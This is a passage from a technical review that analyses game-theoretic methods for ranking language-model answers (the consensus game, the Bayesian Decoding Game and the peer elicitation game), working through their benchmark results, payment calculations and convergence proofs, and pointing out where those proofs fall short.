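| | 13B | 71.2 | 71.5 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7B | 47.3 | 47.4 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
| | 13B | 51.9 | 52.1 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
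| RACE-Middle | 7B | 57.7 | 57.7 | 60.4 | 51.5 | 63.5 |
| | 13B | 60.1 | 60.2 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 68.6 |
| RACE-High | 7B | 46.4 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
| | 13B | 47.9 | 48.4 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| HHH | 7B | 59.3 | 57.9 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 71.5 |
| | 13B | 60.2 | 59.7 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

Equilibrium ranking beat generative ranking in every row, sometimes by more than 10 points, but much of this gain came from the initial policies. On ARC-Challenge, for example, contrasting the two prompts alone raised LLaMA-7B from 47.3% to 56.5%, and playing the game added another 1.8 points. In ten of the twelve rows, the game beat the better of the two initial policies by 1.4 to 3.9 points.

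The game is still somewhat useful when it only matches the better initial policy, because nobody can tell which policy is better without an answer key. With LLaMA-7B, the discriminator was better on MMLU and the generator was better on ARC-Easy, and the game scored near or above the better policy on both benchmarks.

It failed to do this on HHH with LLaMA-13B, scoring 61.1% while the discriminator alone scored 69.2%. Jacob and colleagues got 70.6% by lowering the generator's penalty weight to 0.01 and raising the discriminator's to 1.0, which makes the generator follow the discriminator. But without labeled answers, someone wouldn't know that this was the right change.

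The gains were also small on the two benchmarks where the model writes its own candidate answers. For GSM8K, Jacob and colleagues sampled 20 chains of reasoning per problem and added up the scores of chains that reached the same answer. A majority vote over the 20 chains scored 14.7% with LLaMA-7B and 22.5% with LLaMA-13B. Equilibrium ranking scored 15.1% and 23.0%, with a standard deviation of about half a point across five runs. The model's single default answer scored 10.8% and 14.9%, so nearly all of the improvement came from sampling and voting.

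On TruthfulQA, the best equilibrium score with LLaMA-13B was 39.8% (standard deviation 2.2 points), against 39.1% (standard deviation 1.4 points) for the initial discriminator. With LLaMA-7B, every method that ranked ten sampled answers scored between 34.2% and 34.9%, compared with 33.4% for the default answer.

The game takes little compute because it needs no more queries to the language model once the initial policies are known. Each iteration took about 40 microseconds on average, so 5,000 iterations take about 0.2 seconds.

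### The comparison with much larger models

The paper's best-known claim was that LLaMA-7B with equilibrium ranking could outperform LLaMA-65B and Google's PaLM-540B. On ARC-Challenge, the smaller model scored 58.3%, against published scores of 56.0% for LLaMA-65B and 53.0% for PaLM-540B. On RACE-High, it scored 56.4%, against 51.6% and 49.1%.

These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, and even in 2023 they didn't show that the game could make up for a model's smaller size. Jacob and colleagues applied their ranking methods only to the 7B and 13B models and took the larger models' scores from earlier papers. LLaMA-7B beat both larger models on both tests using self-contrastive ranking, which doesn't involve the game. The larger models might have gained just as much from the same contrast between prompts.

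Scores from different papers can also differ for reasons unrelated to the method. On ARC-Easy, Jacob and colleagues got 68.2% for LLaMA-7B with generative ranking and 71.5% with the game, both lower than the model's original published score of 72.8%.

### The Bayesian Decoding Game

A year later, Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024) proposed a successor, the Bayesian Decoding Game, in *Truth or Deceit?*. It has the same two players, with the discriminator renamed the "verifier", but each player now ranks all n candidates from best to worst. Both earn 1 if their rankings are identical and 0 if they are not.

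Zhang and colleagues state that this ordering game has n! equilibria, one for each possible ranking. Their proof only counts the rankings and doesn't show that the equilibria are exactly the cases where both players choose the same one. This is true if each player picks a single ranking rather than randomizing. When the rankings match, a player who changes theirs alone drops from a payoff of 1 to 0, and when they differ, either player can gain by copying the other. A question with four options therefore has 24 equilibria. Only 6 of them put the right answer first, so picking an equilibrium at random would be no better than blind guessing.

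To narrow the choice, Zhang and colleagues require a separating equilibrium, in which the generator behaves differently when the hidden value is "correct" than when it is "incorrect". This rules out what they call collusion, where the generator's choice is unrelated to the hidden value. If the generator always picked Honolulu, for example, the discriminator could only guess, and both would earn 0.5 on average in the original game. But the requirement doesn't rule out the false agreement on Nairobi, which also separates the two hidden values perfectly. Zhang and colleagues prove that the original game has more than one equilibrium by describing a pair of mirror-image agreements like these.

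They also subtract from the payoff the largest gap between the two players' probabilities for any candidate. This rewards closer agreement, but two players with identical probabilities still get the full payoff even if their ranking is wrong. As in the consensus game, the players depend on their initial policies to agree on the right ranking.

The update rule is Markovian, which means that each player responds only to the latest round and not to the average of all rounds so far:

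$$\pi_G^{(t+1)}(y \mid v) \;\propto\; \exp\left\{\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\pi_D^{(t)}(v \mid y) + \lambda_G \ln \pi_G^{(t)}(y \mid v)}{1/(\eta_G t) + \lambda_G}\right\}$$

The last term in the numerator has also changed, from the initial policy, which piKL uses in every round, to the player's policy in the previous round. The initial policy still determines where play begins, but later rounds are not pulled back toward it.

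Zhang and colleagues report that their game usually settles within 100 rounds, while the consensus game needed about 3,000 in the case they illustrate. The practical benefit is modest because 5,000 rounds take a fraction of a second. In their convergence proof, they state that the gap between the players shrinks by a fixed proportion each round, but they don't derive this from the update rule. Even if the proof is sound, it shows only that the players end up agreeing.

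### A check for plausible wrong answers

The Bayesian Decoding Game has a second stage, meant to catch answers that are "specious", or plausible but wrong. When the players have settled on a ranking, the method labels the top half of the candidates "correct" and the bottom half "incorrect". It then gives each candidate a second score, called disambiguity, for how clearly the answer fits the prompt. It combines the two scores into a measure of reliability:

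$$\text{reliability} = w \times \text{disambiguity} + (1 - w) \times \text{correctness}$$

The method raises the weight w until a candidate from the bottom half overtakes one from the top half, and it flags the candidates that change places. Suppose four candidates have correctness scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and disambiguity scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2. The second and third candidates tie when w is one third and swap places when w is higher, so the method flags both as specious.

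This can identify candidates near the dividing line, but it is poor at catching a convincing falsehood. Zhang and colleagues define a specious output as a wrong answer that both players accept. Such an answer may well rank at the top, and their procedure treats the candidates at the very top and bottom as valid. The dividing line is also arbitrary, since a question with four options and one right answer always has at least one wrong option labelled "correct".

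The disambiguity score doesn't solve this. One of the text measures Zhang and colleagues use is how similar the prompt and answer are in meaning, and "Nairobi" fits a question about someone's birthplace as well as "Honolulu" does.

### Results of the Bayesian Decoding Game

The abstract of *Truth or Deceit?* highlights a score of 78.1 for LLaMA-13B against 76.6 for PaLM-540B. These are percentages on ARC-Easy. The consensus game had already reached 76.4% there with the same small model. The two methods compare as follows, again in percentages:

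| Benchmark | Consensus game, 7B | Bayesian Decoding Game, 7B | Consensus game, 13B | Bayesian Decoding Game, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39.9 | 40.5 | 45.1 | 46.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.5 | 75.3 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 58.3 | 59.6 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| RACE-High | 56.4 | 57.7 | 62.8 | 60.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 34.3 | 35.1 | 38.6 | 40.0 |
| GSM8K | 15.1 | 15.8 | 23.0 | 22.7 |

The newer method did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, but mostly by less than two points. Zhang and colleagues took the consensus game's scores from the earlier paper instead of running it themselves. The largest gain was 3.8 points, on ARC-Easy with LLaMA-7B. The two published scores for that model's plain generator on the same test differ by more than that, 4.6 points, so some of the improvement may come from differences in the code or the prompts.

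Zhang and colleagues also tested the rankings with people. Participants judged ten answers to a school mathematics problem without help, then did the same for other problems with a ranking from each of the two games. The researchers report that both experts and non-experts were more accurate with the Bayesian Decoding Game's ranking.

*From Self-Check to Consensus* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2025), a later version of the work, adds a newer model, DeepSeek-7B, and reports a 12.4% improvement on MMLU. The 2024 paper gives improvements relative to the original score, so a rise from 30.4% to 40.5% counts as 33.2%. If the 12.4% figure is also relative, the gain is less than 12.4 percentage points.

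### One model in both roles

In both papers' main experiments, the same language model plays generator and discriminator. This works best when the model's knowledge is reflected in one role's answers but not the other's. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaMA's two roles chose different answers on 46% to 69% of questions, depending on the benchmark and model size. In a game with two candidate answers, the role with the stronger initial preference tends to determine the outcome.

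If both roles start with the same mistake, the game makes it worse. Suppose we swap the two cities in the example, so that the generator starts at 60% for Nairobi and the discriminator also leans that way. The same 5,000 rounds then end with about 99% for Nairobi. The final probability measures how firmly the players agree, and is very weak evidence that they are right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation, writing that their method can fix low accuracy caused by inconsistency "but not by poor reasoning".

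Using different models in the two roles might help, and Jacob and colleagues note that their method doesn't require a particular kind of generator or discriminator. PEG uses several discriminators and rewards them for shared information instead of simple agreement. But separate models can still make the same mistakes, since, as Liu points out in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, they largely share their pretraining data.

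## 2025: how the peer elicitation game works, step by step

PEG keeps the consensus game's generator but replaces its single discriminator with three. Each discriminator receives Kong's determinant reward, calculated from its own labels and those of the other two, and gets no reward for agreeing with the generator. Chen and colleagues released the method in May 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year.

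In the main experiments, the method works through the questions in batches of eight:

1. The generator answers all eight questions.
2. Each discriminator labels each answer "correct" or "incorrect".
3. The program splits the eight answers into two halves. For every pair of discriminators, it builds a co-report matrix for each half, counting how often the pair gave each combination of labels.
4. For every pair, the program multiplies the determinants of the two matrices. A discriminator's payment is the sum of these products over its two peers.
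5. The program shifts each discriminator's label probabilities in the direction that raises its payment. It runs steps 2 to 5 ten times.
6. The discriminators, with their new probabilities, vote on each answer. The majority label determines the generator's reward, and the program shifts the generator's probabilities too.

### The models and their prompts

All four players have about 7 billion parameters. The generator is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which also serves as one of the three discriminators. The other two discriminators come from DeepSeek. DeepSeek LLM 7B is an ordinary chat model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1 model. Two of the three discriminators therefore belong to the same family as the generator, although Chen and colleagues describe the discriminators as coming from "distinct base models".

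The generator's prompt begins "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about Geology", or whatever the subject is, followed by the question and its options. As in the consensus game, the prompt ends with "Answer:" or "Incorrect Answer:", depending on a hidden value V, which Chen and colleagues call a "correctness label". V determines which kind of answer the prompt requests and doesn't identify the correct option. They don't say how they set it.

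The discriminator's prompt begins "You are an expert evaluator of questions about Geology" and shows one proposed answer without the other options. In the published example, the generator chooses which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it: luster, mass, weight or hardness. Of these options, the discriminator sees only "luster", so it can't reject that answer on the grounds that another fits better. This could matter for the many exam questions that ask for the "best" description.

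### Payments in a published batch

Chen and colleagues give the labels for one batch of eight ARC-Challenge answers before and after the updates. The table below shows the labels from before, with C for "correct" and I for "incorrect". The first row, which the discriminators never see, can be worked out from which majority votes Chen and colleagues mark as right.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
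|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | C | I | C | C | C | C | I | C |
| Qwen2.5 | I | C | C | C | C | I | I | C |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | I | C | C | C | C | I | C | C |
| DeepSeek LLM | C | C | I | C | C | I | I | C |

Chen and colleagues allow any split of the batch, so suppose answers 1 to 4 form the first half. The labels from Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill match on all four, with three C's and one I, so their first determinant is 3 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 3. In the second half, their labels match on two C's and one I and differ once, which gives 2 × 1 − 0 × 1 = 2. The product is 6. The same calculation gives −4 for Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek LLM, and −2 for the two DeepSeek models.

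Qwen2.5 therefore earns 6 − 4 = 2, DeepSeek-R1-Distill earns 6 − 2 = 4, and DeepSeek LLM earns −4 − 2 = −6. These payments do not follow accuracy, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill earns the most with four right labels while the other two have five each. Splitting the answers into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves instead changes the payments to 6, 0 and −6, so the choice of split alone can change which discriminator earns the most.

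Eight answers are too few for a reliable ranking, as one would expect from Kong's method. DeepSeek LLM's payment is negative under both splits, although Chen and colleagues state that the payment is always non-negative. Their statement is true only of the payment's average.

### Two different rewards

The discriminators and the generator have different reward functions:

$$u_{D_i} = \mathbb{E}[p_i], \qquad u_G = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(V = \hat{V})\big]$$

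The discriminator's reward is its expected payment, which is its payment p_i averaged over the labels its policy might produce. In the generator's reward, V̂ is the discriminators' majority label for the generator's answer, and 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The generator therefore earns 1 if the majority label matches the kind of answer it had to give, correct or incorrect.

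PEG rewards the discriminators for shared information and the generator for matching the majority. Chen and colleagues describe the generator's target as the consensus "among high-confidence discriminators", but their formula counts every discriminator equally, regardless of confidence.

PEG leaves the generator out of the discriminators' reward to avoid a problem in the consensus game. In that game, when the generator is asked for a correct answer and gives a wrong one, a discriminator whose private signal is "incorrect" can get a higher reward by reporting "correct", because that label agrees with the generator. In PEG, a discriminator's reward depends only on how its labels relate to those of the other discriminators, so matching the generator does not in itself raise the reward. The generator's mistakes can still affect the rewards, though, because Qwen2.5 is also one of the discriminators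 and may judge its own wrong answer to be correct.

The payments also depend on the generator, because the determinants need a mixture of correct and incorrect answers. If 90% of the answers are correct instead of half, a perfect discriminator's average payment from each perfect peer falls from 9 to about 1.2 per batch, and the payment is zero in about 88% of batches. A more accurate generator therefore makes the payment less useful for telling good discriminators from bad ones. Asking the generator to answer some questions incorrectly would restore the mixture.

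### How the probabilities change

PEG updates each policy with online mirror descent, a standard algorithm for improving a set of probabilities step by step. For a discriminator judging one answer, the rule is:

$$\pi^{(s+1)}(v) = \frac{\pi^{(s)}(v)\, e^{\eta g(v)}}{\sum_{v'} \pi^{(s)}(v')\, e^{\eta g(v')}}$$

Here π⁽ˢ⁾(v) is the probability of label v at iteration s, and η is the learning rate, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1. The gradient g(v) is how fast the discriminator's reward rises as the probability of label v rises. The rule multiplies each probability by e^(η·g(v)), then divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1.

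As an illustration, suppose that a discriminator gives "correct" a probability of 0.45, and that the gradient for "correct" is 4 higher than the gradient for "incorrect". Only this difference matters, because a factor common to both labels cancels out in the division. The update is:

$$\frac{0.45 \times e^{0.1 \times 4}}{0.45 \times e^{0.1 \times 4} + 0.55} = \frac{0.671}{0.671 + 0.55} \approx 0.55$$

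After one iteration, "correct" is the more probable label, so the verdict changes from "incorrect" to "correct". If the difference stayed at 4 for all ten iterations, the probability of "correct" would reach 98%. Even a discriminator that started at 2% would end at 53%.

Mirror descent penalises only the distance from the previous iteration, so starting beliefs have less influence here than in the consensus game, where the piKL algorithm pulled each player back toward its initial policy in every round. Chen and colleagues say that updates should stay within a neighbourhood of a truthful reference policy, but their printed algorithm contains no step that enforces this.

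The generator follows the same rule, but its probabilities move much more slowly because its reward never exceeds 1. If it gives 60% to a wrong option and 40% to the right one, and the majority labels both accurately, one update raises the right option to 42%, and ten would raise it to 64%. This slower movement may matter little for the published results, since the main accuracy scores are for the discriminators' majority vote.

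### What pushes a label up or down

The size and direction of the gradient come from the determinant. Within one half of the batch, suppose that a peer labels A answers "correct" and B answers "incorrect". The discriminator labels a of the first group and b of the second group "correct". The determinant of their co-report matrix then simplifies to:

$$\det M = a(B - b) - b(A - a) = aB - bA$$

If the discriminator changes a label from "incorrect" to "correct" on an answer that the peer calls correct, the count a rises by one and the determinant rises by B. If the peer calls that answer incorrect, the count b rises by one and the determinant falls by A. The payment changes by the change in the determinant multiplied by the determinant of the other half. The difference of 4 in the illustration could arise if the peer calls this answer correct and two others in the same half incorrect, and the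 other half has a determinant of 2.

So when the other half's determinant is positive, the update pushes the discriminator toward the label the peer gave that answer. This is closer to a reward for agreement than the phrase "shared information" suggests. It differs from a simple reward for agreement because the push is stronger toward the label the peer uses less often, disappears if the peer gives every answer in that answer's half the same label, and reverses if the other half's determinant is negative.

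In the published batch, answer 1 was correct, but DeepSeek LLM was the only discriminator to label it "correct". Both peers labeled it "incorrect" and the other three answers in that half "correct". With the first split, the determinants for the second half are 4 and 2, so the total push toward "incorrect" is 3 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 18. If DeepSeek LLM had started with an 80% probability of "correct", one update would have reduced it to 40%.

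Kong's mechanism assumes that a judge has no information about a peer's report beyond what its own private signal provides. PEG's discriminators don't receive each other's labels either, but the gradient used to update them contains information about those labels for each question.

That calculation uses the exact gradient, but Chen and colleagues' published algorithm estimates it from sampled labels with the log-derivative trick. It multiplies the payment for the whole batch by the gradient of the logarithm of each sampled label's probability. If the payment is −6, this pushes the discriminator away from all eight labels it gave, including the right ones. Over many samples, these errors cancel and the average matches the exact gradient, but with few samples the estimate is noisy.

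Batch size also changes the size of each step, because the payment uses raw counts. If two discriminators always agree and say "correct" half the time, each pushes the other's labels with a strength of 1 in a batch of four and 8 in a batch of eight. Chen and colleagues tried batches of 4 to 15 questions. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, with a slight decline on the three harder benchmarks as batches grew. They suggest that larger batches contain more varied questions, which makes it harder for the discriminators to agree. If they kept the learning rate at 0.1, the larger steps could also explain the decline.

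### The same batch after the updates

Chen and colleagues present the second set of labels for the eight ARC-Challenge answers as an example of improved agreement and accuracy. Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill label all eight answers "correct", while DeepSeek LLM labels the first three "incorrect" and the rest "correct". The majority vote is now right on six answers instead of five.

The determinant payment was meant to make this pattern worthless. Every pair of discriminators now includes at least one that labels every answer "correct", so every determinant is zero, and each discriminator receives a payment of zero however the program splits the batch. The majority vote scores six out of eight because six of the generator's answers were right. Before the updates, the majority correctly rejected answer 7, which attributes the cracks in the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa to tectonic movements,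 but now all three discriminators accept it.

We can't tell from one batch how often this happens, and Chen and colleagues may have picked this one because its labels changed a lot. But it is a poor example of the reward working as intended, because the reward gives no reason to prefer the final labels.

### Whether PEG is training-free

Chen and colleagues say that PEG works "without supervision or fine-tuning", but parts of the paper read as if the models themselves change. The notation gives each model its own parameters, and the printed algorithm takes gradients with respect to them and outputs a set of "final parameters". The printed update also doesn't quite make sense for a model's weights, because the exponential rule needs one number per label, while a gradient with respect to the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model has 7 billion entries.

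The reported run times suggest a simpler procedure. Chen and colleagues list "initial policy extraction" as a separate stage, run on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip. The updates ran on an RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 gaming card, and took less than 20 seconds for each dataset. That card has 11 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of one 7-billion-parameter model need about 14 at the usual 16-bit precision, so it is very unlikely that the card updated three such models on thousands of questions in that time. Chen and colleagues almost certainly read the probabilities out of the models once, stored them in a table, and adjusted only the table.

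If so, PEG is training-free in the sense that Jacob and colleagues used for the consensus game, and the models learn nothing from playing. Adjusting the probabilities for a question about minerals has no effect on any other question, so the whole procedure must be repeated for each new batch. The game changes only the probabilities for the questions in the current batch, although Chen and colleagues write that PEG encourages "cross-agent learning".

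The method is less clearly training-free in its theory than in its experiments. To keep the policies close to truthful behaviour, Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a model already fine-tuned to report truthfully. That fine-tuning would change the model's weights and probably require labelled examples. The experiments use publicly available models with no fine-tuning for this task.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, uses peer prediction to post-train language models as well as to evaluate them. Post-training changes a model's weights, so what the model learns can carry over to new questions, but it takes far more compute than adjusting a table.

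### Access and cost

Chen and colleagues count PEG among the methods that need "only black-box access" to language models. Black-box access usually means that a user can send text to a model and receive text back, but PEG also needs token probabilities. It uses the probabilities of the tokens A and B at the start of each discriminator's reply, and the generator's probability for each answer option. Anyone who runs an open model can read these directly. Users of a commercial service can do so only if the company reveals the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

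Where a company provides only text, a user could estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question many times and counting how often that answer appears. With 100 replies and a true probability of 45%, the estimate would typically be off by about five percentage points, enough to land on the wrong side of 50% fairly often. This would also require 100 times as many queries.

Reading the first token of a reply may disadvantage some models. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill to write out its reasoning before it answers, but the prompt limits the reply to a single letter.

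Extracting the probabilities takes about 10 minutes per 1,000 questions, or about 78 minutes for all 7,787 ARC questions. This stage takes up nearly all of PEG's running time, and a plain majority vote among the same discriminators would need the same probabilities. Scoring and updating add almost no time, but they only rework these probabilities and collect no new evidence about the questions.

The determinant payment also requires at least four answers to questions from the same distribution. A benchmark easily provides these, but a chatbot usually receives one question at a time, so it would have to collect related questions before it could score any answers.

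### What longer answers would need

Chen and colleagues limit PEG to factual question answering and name medical decision support, scientific fact-checking and policy summaries as future uses. The discriminators could label a paragraph as easily as a multiple-choice option, but the generator's policy needs a fixed list of candidates. The consensus game got around this by sampling several answers from the model and using them as the list, and PEG could do the same. It could then choose only among the sampled answers, so if all of them were wrong, the updates couldn't produce a right one.

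Longer texts are also difficult, because a single label can't describe a paragraph with nine true statements and one false one. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* splits a draft into atomic claims, which are small enough to be simply true or false, and collects a verdict on each claim from every source. This would give PEG the short labels it needs, and a long answer might contain enough claims to fill a batch. But the payment assumes independent tasks, and claims from the same text often depend on one another. For example, if a biography confuses two people with the same name, most of its claims may be wrong for the same reason.

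The discriminators could also write their assessments in prose. Two written assessments almost never match word for word, so a table of matching reports would be useless. Lu, Xu and colleagues want to reward people for writing informative reviews, so they use a language model to predict one reviewer's text from another's. A review scores highly if it makes the peer's review easier to predict. This extends peer prediction to free text, but the scores depend on how well the model predicts, whereas PEG's payment needs only a count of labels.

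## 2025: what the proofs show and what they assume

Chen and colleagues prove three results about PEG: honest reporting is each discriminator's best policy, the players learn with little regret, and their policies converge to a truthful equilibrium. The first proof is valid, but it applies to a different kind of judge from the one in the algorithm. The other two depend on assumptions that the discriminators' reward does not satisfy.

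### The three results

The first result comes from Kong and requires at least two discriminators and four tasks. Let X be a discriminator's private signal and S any rule for turning signals into reports. Whatever the peers do:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_i \mid \text{report } X\,] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\,p_i \mid \text{report } S(X)\,]$$

Honesty maximises the expected payment from each peer, and therefore the total, because each expected payment is proportional to the square of DMI and garbling a private signal can't raise DMI.

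The second result concerns regret, the gap between what a player earned over T iterations and what the best fixed policy would have earned:

$$\text{Regret}(T) \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt 2}{\sqrt 2 - 1}\, M \sqrt{2\,K\,D\,T}$$

M is a limit on the size of the gradients, K is the number of tasks, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best policy and the starting one. Because the bound grows with the square root of T, the average regret per iteration shrinks towards zero.

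The proof is the standard one for mirror descent and requires a concave reward, meaning that a straight line between two points on the reward's graph never lies above the graph. The gradient then limits how much better any other policy could do. Summing this limit over T iterations gives a bound of D/η + ηTM²/2 for a single task, and a learning rate η proportional to 1/√T makes both terms grow as √T.

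The third result is last-iterate convergence, which concerns the final policies rather than their average. If the learning rate falls as 1/tᵖ, with p between ½ and 1, the discriminators' policies converge to "the unique Nash equilibrium" π*. The proof tracks the total divergence between π* and the current policies, and claims that each iteration lowers this total by at least:

$$\mu\,\eta\,d^{2} - C\,\eta^{2}$$

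Here d is the distance between the current policies and π*, η is the learning rate, and μ and C are positive constants. The first term is the progress towards π*, and the second allows for the error from taking steps of finite size. With this learning rate, the errors have a finite sum but the step sizes have an infinite one, so the policies converge to π*.

The proofs use or state six assumptions:

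| Assumption | Where it matters | The case that Chen and colleagues make |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks are similar: all come from one distribution | Honesty | Each round presents the same subjects and problems |
| Each judge uses one strategy for all tasks | Honesty | Tasks have the same structure, with nothing specific to adapt to |
| Judges are independent given the truth | Listed with honesty, but the proof doesn't use it | Discriminators run separately |
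| Rewards are concave near a truthful policy | Regret, convergence | The truthful policy maximises the reward, and updates stay close to it |
| Gradients are bounded | Regret, convergence | Standard in convex optimisation |
| Gradients are strictly monotone | Convergence | None; the proof asserts it |

### Honest reports can be wrong

If three discriminators learned the same misconception in pretraining, all three are reporting truthfully when they label it "correct". The result gives them no incentive to label it differently, although Chen and colleagues write that PEG promotes outputs that are "not only consistent but also correct".

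Independence given the truth would help turn honest reports into accurate votes, as long as the discriminators were also better than chance. Running the models separately stops them from communicating and makes their sampled labels independent for a given question and answer. But the assumption covers all incorrect answers together, and some are much more convincing than others, so the models' errors can still be correlated.

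Suppose half of the incorrect answers are obviously wrong and each discriminator accepts 10% of them, while the other half are plausible and each discriminator accepts 70%. Each then accepts 40% of incorrect answers overall. If their errors are independent within each half, two discriminators both accept 1% of the obvious answers and 49% of the plausible ones, or 25% overall. If their errors were independent given only the truth, they would both accept 16%. This gap would appear even if the two models had no training data in common.

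The guarantee also applies only on average, while the definition of incentive compatibility in PEG requires the reward for honesty to be at least as high as for any other report, for every combination of private signals. With four tasks, suppose a judge's signals are "correct, incorrect" in both halves, while an honest peer's are "correct, incorrect" and then "incorrect, correct". The determinants are 1 and −1, so the judge's reward for honesty is −1. Reversing the labels in the second half would have given a reward of 1. The judge can't know this in advance, so honesty is still the best policy in expectation, but the mechanism doesn't meet the stricter definition.

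A more serious difficulty is that a language model's private signal is a probability, which the model has to turn into one of two labels, "correct" or "incorrect". Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study judges whose signals are finer than their reports, and DMI is generally not truthful for them.

With two labels, DMI is the magnitude of a covariance, so a discriminator scores highest by reporting "correct" whenever its peer is more likely than usual to do so. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time and the peer is perfect, so the peer reports "correct" 90% of the time. If the discriminator gives an answer a 70% chance of being right, it should expect the peer to report "correct" with 70% probability, which is less than usual. It therefore scores higher by reporting "incorrect", even though by its own estimate the answer is probably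 right.

### Copying a peer

Kong's theorem covers judges who apply one rule to every task, such as "report honestly" or "flip 10% of labels". *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) gives a good defence of this assumption for human judges. It shows, for the mechanisms it studies, that if judges see equivalent tasks in random order, a judge who changes strategy between tasks earns the same average reward as one who uses a single blend of those strategies.

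*Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) gives a stronger defence of DMI itself. Honesty is still a best response when a judge can look at all its tasks before choosing any labels, provided that each peer uses one rule for all tasks. With four tasks, a judge can expect to earn something only if, in each half, its two signals differ from each other and so do its two reports. It can then either match or reverse its signals in each half, and matching in both halves is optimal.

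The condition on the peers is essential. Frongillo considers a peer who always reports "correct, incorrect, correct, incorrect" without looking at the tasks. If each answer has an even chance of being correct, an honest judge scores 0 on average, while one who copies the pattern scores 1 every time. Two honest judges who always agree average ¼, which is also less than two judges score when both follow the pattern.

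Shuffling the tasks would defeat that pattern, which depends on their order. It wouldn't help in PEG, where each discriminator has a separate pair of label probabilities for each question, and every update changes each pair separately. Chen and colleagues support the similar-tasks assumption by pointing out that each round uses the same problems, but this reuse makes things worse. The assumption requires the tasks within a batch to be independent draws from one distribution, and repeating the batch doesn't make them independent. With ten repetitions, the update rule can fit each discriminator's labels to its peers' labels on those particular questions ten times.

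Questions within a batch may also differ in kind. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) allows for this by giving each task its own joint distribution of signals, but PEG uses Kong's payment, which assumes that all tasks share one distribution.

The push towards a peer's labels, already visible in the published batch, also appears when the labels are probabilities. Let pᵢ(k) be the probability that discriminator i labels answer k "correct", and let m be the number of answers in one half of the batch. For fixed questions, the expected determinant with peer j, and its derivative, are:

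$$\mathbb{E}[\det M] = m\sum_k p_i(k)\,p_j(k) - \sum_k p_i(k)\sum_k p_j(k)$$

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\det M]}{\partial p_i(k)} = m\,\big(p_j(k) - \bar p_j\big)$$

Here p̄ⱼ is the peer's average probability of "correct" in that half. If the other half's expected determinant is positive, the update raises the probability of "correct" wherever the peer's probability is above p̄ⱼ, and lowers it elsewhere. The discriminator's own assessment of the answer doesn't appear in the formula.

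The update rewards copying. Suppose each half of a batch has two correct and two incorrect answers. One discriminator labels every answer correctly, and its only peer wrongly rejects one correct answer in each half. If the first discriminator reports honestly, its determinants are 2 and 2 and its payment is 4. If it copies the peer's labels, including the mistakes, its determinants are 3 and 3 and its payment is 9. In Kong's setting, a judge can't exploit this because it can't know which answers the peer gets wrong.

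Comparing each probability with the average can also make all three discriminators reject an answer that they would have accepted at the start. Suppose that each half contains four answers, and all three discriminators give them probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 60% of being right. They all consider the last answer more likely right than wrong, but 60% is below the average of 84%. With exact gradients and PEG's learning rate of 0.1, ten iterations reduce that answer's probability to about 20%, so all three discriminators reject it.

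The best reply is that copying can still improve accuracy. Each discriminator has two peers, and if the three rarely make the same errors, a discriminator that disagrees with both peers is more likely to be wrong than they are. A peer whose labels are unrelated to the discriminator's in the other half also has little influence, because the determinant there is close to zero. The update therefore works somewhat like a weighted vote, so it is reasonable to expect more accurate labels. But this argument has little to do with the theorem about honesty, which implies that a discriminator that began by reporting its verdicts honestly would have no reason to change any of them.

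### Concavity and regret

The assumption of bounded gradients holds. In a batch of eight with two peers, the gradient on a label can't exceed 24. The generator's reward is also concave, because it is linear in the generator's own probabilities when the discriminators are fixed.

Chen and colleagues assume that the discriminators' reward is concave, but it is not. They justify the assumption by noting that the truthful policy maximises the reward. However, a reward that isn't concave can still have its maximum at the edge of the possible range, and the truthful policy is at that edge because a discriminator can't flip fewer than 0% of its labels. A discriminator that flips 0%, 10% or 20% of labels in each direction gets 100%, 64% or 36% of the full expected reward. If the reward were concave, the middle figure would be at least 68%, the average of the other two.

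This also applies to the separate probabilities that PEG adjusts for each question. The expected payment from a peer is then the product of two linear functions, one for each half of the batch. Such a product curves upward in some directions and downward in others, so keeping the policies close to a truthful one doesn't make the reward concave. The regret bound is therefore unproven for the discriminators. The experiments also ran for only ten iterations with a fixed learning rate, and with a fixed rate the bound grows in proportion to T rather than √T.

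Even a valid regret bound would be little evidence of honesty. The theorem compares a player with the best fixed policy of any kind, although the abstract says the comparison is with "the best fixed truthful strategy". If all peers always say "correct", every policy earns zero, so a discriminator has no regret whatever it does.

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) prove this more generally in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*. For any peer-prediction mechanism that pays according to a fixed number of recent rounds, some no-regret learning algorithms don't lead two players to report honestly. In their counterexample, the players agree in advance on a sequence of reports that ignores their signals.

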